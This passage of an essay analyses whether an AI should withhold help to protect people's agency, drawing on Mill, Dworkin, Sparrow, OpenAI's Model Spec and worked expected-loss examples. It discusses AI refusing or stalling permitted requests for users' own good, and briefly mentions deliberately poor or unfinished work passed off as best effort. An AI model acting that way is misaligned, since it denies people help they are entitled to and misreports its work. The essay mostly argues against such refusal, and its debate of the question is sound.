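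The example supports withholding help less than it first seems to. The student has come to learn programming, so the mentor is serving an aim the student already has. Someone who hires a programmer to build a website, by contrast, would be annoyed by a talk about persistence. The mentor also explains the problem openly.

Liu and colleagues call measures such as limits on use, or an AI that asks guiding questions, "band-aids", because people would still be tempted to hand over the work. They want developers to train AI to improve what people can do without it as well as with it. Such training could make AI refuse more often or teach better, but their trials did not test either result.

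The comparison group in those trials had no AI at all, so it is the closest match to an AI that refuses to help. In the second fraction trial, this group did about as well on the final problems as the people who had used the AI for hints. The comparison is weak because people chose how to use the AI, but it gives no sign that refusal would have served the hint users better. In the high-school trial, the guided version of the AI removed only part of the harm, so refusing altogether might still protect exam marks slightly better, but this falls far short of showing that nothing milder works.

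A mild measure was also enough in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues. When they capped how far the AI could shift the value of any option, the person kept choosing among all four. They call this trivial because the cap directly prevents the harm, but the AI kept making recommendations under the cap.

Refusal also works only if people can't easily get the help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives outside developers wide freedom, partly because OpenAI expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. A company that withheld help on its own would mainly send its customers to another. Withholding would change how people live only if nearly every provider withheld the same things. But the more providers did so, the harder it would be to justify an AI's right to impose that decision, because people would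 have fewer alternatives.

### Whether a kind AI may decide

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would not be enough to make sure that a superintelligent AI stays friendly to humanity, a problem that has worried writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. For example, a kind owner's pet may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

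Sparrow rejects the defence that an AI withholding help would interfere only for people's good, because a dictator who does the same is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge a decision and stop it when the reasons don't convince them. By this standard, if someone can't overrule an AI that refuses to write them a novel for their own good, they are not free, even if the AI is right that the refusal benefits them.

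Refusing to help doesn't obviously count as interference. A neighbour who won't mow my lawn doesn't dominate me, because I can mow it myself or pay someone else. The same is true of most refusals by today's chatbots. In the target setting, however, people would have no wages and perhaps only one provider, so whoever controlled the help would control most of what those people could do.

Sparrow's argument does not favour a generous AI either. An AI that grants every request could stop tomorrow, so people who depend on it are still at its mercy. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider developing superintelligence. For a society that already has a superintelligence, the argument is still a reason to prefer refusals that people can appeal against or switch off.

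Mitelut and colleagues share the fear of losing control but draw almost the opposite conclusion about who should judge. They argue that people's feeling of being in control is a poor guide to how much control they have, so AI systems must increasingly evaluate how an action will affect human agency. The Kenyan trial gives a little support to the idea that the feeling can differ from the reality, since people there felt slightly less in control while starting more businesses. In a footnote, Mitelut and colleagues even allow that AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer than AI that served the goals people chose.

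The two positions conflict less if judging an effect is separate from deciding what to do about it. A physiotherapist may know better than the patient that a crutch is weakening the good leg. That is a reason to tell the patient, and perhaps to suggest exercises, but not to take the crutch away. Likewise, an AI that noticed someone's writing getting worse could tell them and let them decide. Knowing more than someone justifies deciding for them only when they can't use the information themselves, as with small children.

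OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more practical reason for caution. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. It would be inconsistent for a model to help with that but refuse to write a wedding speech because the groom ought to practise writing.

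### What AI developers say about dependence

Neither company treats all reliance as harmful. Askell and Carlsmith write that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and show that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

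Askell and Carlsmith also restrict how Claude may decline. It need not always give its reasons, but it must be open about not helping, and it must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. This rules out quietly leaving part of a task undone so that the person has something to do.

Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse on reflection. If it guesses wrongly, it could withhold help because of a preference the person doesn't have. Asking the person would often settle the question, although Askell and Carlsmith also warn against checking in more than simple tasks require.

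OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and says it wants to avoid paternalism. The October 2025 *Model Spec* nevertheless includes a rule about keeping users connected to the wider world. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in the forum post *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, summarised the rule as avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at the highest level of authority, so users can't turn it off. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

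According to the same post, OpenAI estimates that the share of replies breaking its standards on emotional reliance fell by 80 per cent, and experts who compared answers found 42 per cent fewer undesired ones. Both figures measure the model's replies and don't show whether anyone became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

*AI craziness mitigation efforts* is more critical of Anthropic. When the company gave Claude a memory of past conversations, it also told the model to be especially careful not to let users become attached to or dependent on it. The warning signs it listed included ordinary remarks such as "talking to you helps". The post argues that this instruction would spoil many harmless conversations, and that people in real trouble would probably not put it that way.

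The objection has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of users depend on an AI in a harmful way. A set of warning signs picks out 80 per cent of them, along with 10 per cent of everyone else. Of the people it picks out, the share who really are harmfully dependent is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14 per cent.

About six in seven would have been fine. The mistake does them very little harm if the AI only mentions a local walking group, but a good deal more if it stops talking to them.

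### Four ways of holding back

People who say that an AI should sometimes hold back may have very different acts in mind.

| What the AI does | Closest evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to relieve serious suffering | Kenya and Marienthal | Relief helps, and hardship may itself make people passive |
| Refuses to finish a task | Fraction and reading trials | People who do the work themselves do somewhat better soon afterwards |
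| Offers a hint first | High-school mathematics trial | Guidance can do less harm than answers when someone is learning |
| Follows a person's own request to be left to try | No direct test | Unknown, though the person has chosen it |

Results about unfinished tasks do not support refusing to relieve suffering. Nobody in the fraction trials was hungry, ill or frightened, and the people without an AI were at most inconvenienced for a few minutes. In Marienthal, the families with the least money were also the most passive, so an AI that tried to build people's character by leaving them in need might weaken them instead.

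Evidence that hints help people learn doesn't justify refusing to give the answer either. Someone given a hint can ask again, and a student who is still stuck after two hints can see the solution and learn from it. The evidence also doesn't show that hints are useful outside learning. A woman whose boiler fails on a freezing night wants the heating back on, and guiding questions about water pressure would delay that.

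An AI that refuses to finish one task can also leave a person with less effort for another. The meal and laundry vouchers in Nairobi seem to have had the opposite effect. If an AI made a novelist fill in her own tax return, it would protect a skill she may not care about and leave her less effort for her book. The fraction trials couldn't detect this effect because participants had no other tasks to do.

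Honouring a person's request to be left to try is the easiest of the four to justify, because the AI is carrying out the person's decision. The care-home study in which residents did better with more choice weakly supports this. It doesn't support an AI imposing the same restriction unasked, since that would take a choice away.

People also change their minds. Suppose a man learning chess asks an AI not to show him the best move until he has thought for an hour, but asks for it after twenty minutes. Under the rules OpenAI published in October 2025, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so the AI would show him the move. An AI that followed the standard of Askell and Carlsmith might first remind him of his plan, then show him the move if he still wanted it.

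## Who bears the burden of proof

The studies don't settle whether unlimited help from AI would erode people's agency, but anyone who builds such an AI has to decide how it will treat requests in the meantime. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding while a question is open. It makes one option the default, and anyone who wants a different one has to produce evidence for it. In *The Subjection of Women*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives the example of a murder charge, where the accusers must prove guilt and the accused need not prove innocence.

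Lawyers call the amount of evidence required the standard of proof. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family won a civil case over the same death because civil courts require less evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that some theorists express these standards as probabilities: more than 50 per cent for an ordinary civil claim, 75 to 80 per cent for a weightier one, such as committing someone to hospital, and about 95 per cent for a criminal conviction.

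These theorists work out the standard from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Convicting someone is justified when

chance of guilt / chance of innocence > cost of convicting the innocent / cost of acquitting the guilty.

If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury needs to be at least 90 per cent sure of guilt to convict, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, likewise argues that judges should minimise the expected harm from errors. But criminal law uses the same standard for war crimes and petty theft, as Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. A single standard would work badly for AI, because wrongly refusing to explain a medicine can do far more damage than wrongly refusing to write an essay.

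### Helping unless someone shows harm

When an AI refuses to help, the person loses something immediately, whereas it is only a prediction that helping would erode their agency. They also asked for the help, which is some evidence that it is good for them.

In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill puts the burden on whoever recommends government interference, mainly because people know their own affairs better than officials do and care about them more. *On Liberty* adds the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and he is an adult in his right mind, the bystander should only warn him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The harm from AI help is at most a risk, so by this reasoning an AI should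 warn the person and then help.

Mill's argument about knowledge would be weaker against an AI that understood people better than they understood themselves. But Dworkin's *Paternalism* finds a second argument in Mill, that being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise. The philosopher Joel Feinberg likewise held that a person's life belongs to that person alone. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* quotes him as placing the burden of proof on "whoever advocates legal coercion".

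Declining to help someone is not obviously coercion. Mill allows people to withhold "optional good offices" from someone whose conduct they dislike, except those that would improve him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an omission as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy. It describes a father who puts one child's inheritance under another child's control in his will. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father took away any freedom.

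A refusal restricts people more when they can't get the help elsewhere, so the burden of proof on whoever refuses should grow with their control over the alternatives. A company that sells one chatbot among many needs little justification for declining to write essays.

Some written instructions for AI already include this presumption. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a passage that calls withholding help from people on the assumption that they can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". No trial could settle the moral question of whether it is disrespectful, but whether it is usually mistaken is a factual question. The high-school students whose exam marks fell after unrestricted use of GPT-4 may be an exception. Mill would in any case reverse the burden for children, placing it on anyone who objects to a protective rule.

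The presumption can also give way for adults. Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that paternalistic rules differ enormously in how much they restrict people. A law requiring seat belts hardly affects how a driver lives, whereas a theocracy may dictate nearly every important choice. Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to reject a trivial interference that prevents an enormous harm. An AI should therefore need much less evidence to justify offering a hint before the answer than to justify refusing the answer altogether.

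### Caution until someone shows safety

Mill also provides much of the case for caution. He thought that relying on help usually harms people, even when the help itself does good. He called help "a tonic, not a sedative" for someone paralysed by discouragement, but only if it doesn't replace the person's own labour and skill.

He also made exceptions to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. One is for decisions they can't undo, since a choice is better evidence of what suits someone if they could have reversed it after trying it. Another is for education, because the people who most need it may be the least aware of that. Similarly, if AI weakened people's wish to do things for themselves, those most affected might be the least likely to complain.

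*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, gives some support to this worry. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The ratings measure what users liked at the time and don't establish whether anyone lost agency, but they are a reason not to treat user satisfaction as proof of safety.

If everyone received unlimited help at once, there would be nobody without it to compare them with. A teacher who judges pupils' persistence against that of their classmates wouldn't notice if every child gave up twice as easily as children once did. Records from earlier decades would help, but schools and families would have changed in other ways too.

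Shared habits may be harder to recover than skills. Someone can relearn plumbing from a book but can't single-handedly revive a street's habit of mending one another's taps. The colonoscopy studies and the fraction trials don't show that even a loss of skill would be permanent, so the case for caution rests more on the size of the possible loss than on its likelihood.

In environmental policy, this kind of reasoning is called the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003) quotes several versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* distinguishes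 weak and strong versions in a similar way.

Applied to AI, the Rio wording of the precautionary principle would mean that developers couldn't cite uncertainty as a reason not to measure dependence. The Wingspread wording would require them to show that help was safe before offering it.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. Withholding AI help might cause people to abandon projects they care about, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't. It might even make people more passive, as hardship may have done in Marienthal. If a developer must prove that help is safe before giving it, anyone who wants to withhold help must also prove that withholding it is safe, and neither of them can provide that proof.

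According to Sunstein, the precautionary principle seems to give an answer partly because people mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain. People who grew up before AI might fear losing their skills and see AI's help as a bonus, while their grandchildren might fear losing that help and use the same principle to defend it.

The objection is weaker against the Rio version, which applies only to serious or irreversible harm and calls only for cost-effective measures. Irreversibility is a good reason to be more careful with one option than another. An AI that withholds an essay can provide it the next day, while a lost habit of writing might take years to rebuild. But withholding help can also be irreversible, as when a man spends his last healthy year filling in forms that an AI could have handled.

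### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlimited help has a 20 per cent chance of eroding people's agency, which would be a loss of 100. Withholding the help prevents this but costs a certain 30. The expected loss from full help is

0.2 × 100 = 20,

so full help is better than withholding. It stops being better when the chance of erosion reaches 30 per cent.

The rule for juries gives the same threshold. Wrongly withholding help causes a loss of 30. Wrongly helping causes a loss of 100, but withholding would have caused a loss of 30 anyway, so the mistake adds 70. Withholding is then justified when the odds of erosion exceed 30 to 70, or a probability of 30 per cent. This is a lower standard than a civil court uses.

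Someone who favours the presumption for helping could reply that the 30 doesn't include the wrong of overruling a person. If that wrong were worth another 37, the harm of withholding would total 67, and the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. Dworkin writes that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. That two-to-one ratio of harms implies a standard of 2/3, which is about the same. How heavy the burden should be depends partly on how bad it is to be overruled, which no study can measure.

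The developer could also give full help and monitor its effects. Suppose that monitoring catches erosion early 80 per cent of the time. By then the loss is 10, and the AI starts withholding at the usual cost of 30. If erosion would occur, the expected loss is

0.8 × (10 + 30) + 0.2 × 100 = 52,

and since the chance of erosion is 20 per cent, the overall figure is 0.2 × 52 = 10.4. Monitored help remains better than withholding until the chance of erosion reaches 30 / 52, or about 58 per cent.

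| Chance of erosion | Full help | Withholding | Monitored help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 10.4 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 26 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 31.2 |

Someone who puts the chance of erosion at 50 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should therefore both choose monitored help, if they accept the other numbers.

Those numbers favour monitoring because they assume it is free and never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly reported erosion in 10 per cent of the cases where help was safe, the expected loss would rise by 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4, to 12.8. Failing to notice erosion matters more. If monitoring caught it only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because it relied on how satisfied people were, monitored help would be better than withholding only if the chance of erosion was below 34 per cent.

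Monitoring also helps less when the harm is irreversible, because more of the damage remains after someone notices it.

| Permanent loss by the time monitoring catches it | Expected loss at a 20% chance of erosion | Chance at which withholding becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 58% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 39% |
| 70 | 20 | 30% |

In the last row, monitoring is no better than giving full help without it, because stopping the help would prevent a further loss of 30 but would also cause a loss of 30. The case for monitoring therefore depends on finding signs that appear early, while people can still recover.

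### Evidence that people can't check

Suppose an AI far more capable than any psychologist concludes from millions of conversations that writing essays for people harms them. Nobody else can follow the analysis. The AI may be right, and its evidence may be strong enough to justify refusing to write them. But a mistaken AI could report the same conclusion just as confidently, and so could an AI whose maker saves money when it does less work.

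Take the 20 per cent chance of harm from the example, which is odds of 0.25. A sound AI, let us say, reports harm 90 per cent of the time when harm is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Its report should multiply the odds by nine, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69 per cent. Now suppose people think there is an even chance that the AI would report harm whatever the truth. The report is then only

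(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.7

times as likely if the harm is real, and the probability rises only to 30 per cent. At that level, monitored help is still clearly better than withholding.

Mill thought a ban could hardly ever be justified unless people of ordinary good intentions could come to agree that they ought not to want what it forbids. He also warned that the most dangerous arrangement is one where the rulers are highly intelligent and everyone else's abilities have withered. An AI that restricted people based on evidence they couldn't follow would fit this description quite well, even if it did so to protect their abilities.

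People can sometimes check a prediction without understanding the reasoning behind it. The AI could predict which of two groups will do worse at unaided work in six months, and let outsiders run the comparison. A record of accurate predictions would justify more trust in its forecasts about skills, but little more trust in its judgement of how much those skills are worth.

Even sound statistics about a group may not justify refusing one person. In a well-known legal puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, but most people think the organisers shouldn't win a case against that spectator on this evidence alone. An AI is in the same position as the organisers if it refuses to give someone a complete answer because most people who ask for one lose skill. It can usually get better evidence by asking what the person is trying to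 do.

### Consent and opting out

When someone asks an AI to hold back, the AI doesn't need to prove that holding back is good for them. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. The crew were right to leave him tied up, because he gave the first order to guard against the later ones. But the request has to come beforehand. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, people's later gratitude doesn't justify overruling their voluntary choice now. Dworkin allows parents more room to restrict their children, where the restriction is a kind of bet that the child will eventually see the point of it.

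People can also consent to unlimited help, but Feinberg sets a stricter standard for voluntary choice when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. The person should be sober, under no pressure and well informed. At present nobody could tell them how likely they are to lose agency. An AI could still tell them that the risk is unknown, and people can reasonably accept an unknown risk, as some patients do when they choose a new operation.

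*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to support users' well-being, proposes letting users choose how much a model pushes back, see its reasons and override it. It acknowledges that default settings would still steer people. For example, more staff save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, even though anyone can leave. A model that gave a hint first and the full answer on a second request would have a mild default of this kind. If the opt-out were hidden three menus down, the default would be close to a ban for anyone who never found it.

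Individual choices don't protect shared habits. Thirty law students might all prefer to learn to draft contracts themselves, yet each uses AI because the others do and the examiners rank them against one another. Letting each student switch it off would change nothing, but they might vote to switch it off for everyone. Dworkin, following Mill, doesn't count such rules as paternalistic, because they carry out a judgement that people have made themselves but can't act on separately. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define human flourishing. The students have a much better claim to decide the rule about contracts than the company that sells the AI, though a student who voted against the rule may still have a complaint.

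### Testing in stages

Dworkin contrasts two burdens of proof that are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. The maker of a new drug has to produce some evidence of having tested it, but citizens don't have to show that their private conduct is good for them. A company about to give millions of people a new kind of AI help is like the drug maker, so it is reasonable to expect it to look for lasting harm first. But a woman who asks that AI to plan her garden is in the citizen's position and shouldn't have to prove that the help won't weaken her, and the company can have a duty to test without its AI being entitled to refuse her.

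Releasing a new kind of help in stages would keep a comparison group for a while. Choosing whole towns at random to receive it first would also show some of the changes in shared habits that a trial of scattered individuals would miss. However, people in the other towns would have to wait longer for the help.

The example gives a rough idea of the price. Spread the cost of withholding evenly over 60 years, and suppose that a two-year trial in a few towns settles whether the help is safe. Waiting costs 30 × 2/60 = 1. If the help proves harmful, which has a 20 per cent chance, withholding it for the other 58 years costs 29. The expected loss, leaving out the harm to the few towns in the trial, is

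1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8,

which is better than monitored help for everyone at 10.4. If the answer took 20 years, the figure would be 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, and monitored help would be better. Staged release is therefore most useful for harms that show up quickly. Waiting to see how children turn out as adults could cost more than it saves, unless the harm to them would be much larger than in the example.

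### A study an AI could run

An AI company could test whether finishing tasks for people erodes their agency without denying anyone help they needed. It would invite adult users to join a year-long study and tell them its purpose. Each participant would name two or three things they wanted to do that year, such as writing a family history or learning to repair a bicycle. Letting participants choose would avoid a weakness of the fraction trials, where researchers chose the tasks.

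A lottery would assign half the participants an AI that completed whatever they asked for. The other half would get an AI that, for the projects they had named, began with a hint or a question and gave the full answer if they asked again. Both versions would respond immediately and in full to anything involving health, safety, money or a legal deadline. Participants could switch versions or leave at any time without losing their normal service.

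Participants would also agree at the start to a few days without AI help on their projects. They wouldn't know the dates in advance and could cancel any of the days. On those days, researchers would record how much people did and how well. Every few months, researchers would ask whether participants had started anything new, what they had given up and whether they minded. Interviews would help to distinguish someone who had lost heart from someone who had finished a project, such as a family history, and was content to do nothing.

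The number of people needed depends on how small an effect matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people.

If half the hint group switched to full answers on the first day, the average difference would shrink to about 0.05, and each group would need four times as many participants, or roughly 6,300. A large AI company has enough users to run a study of that size.

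The AI could deliver both kinds of help and collect the answers, but because the company has an interest in the result, outside researchers should hold the records and publish their analysis plan beforehand. They should collect as little private conversation as possible. They should set in advance the level of harm that would end the study early, and use the same threshold for both groups, because the hints might be the harmful version. At the end, participants would see their own results and choose which version to keep.
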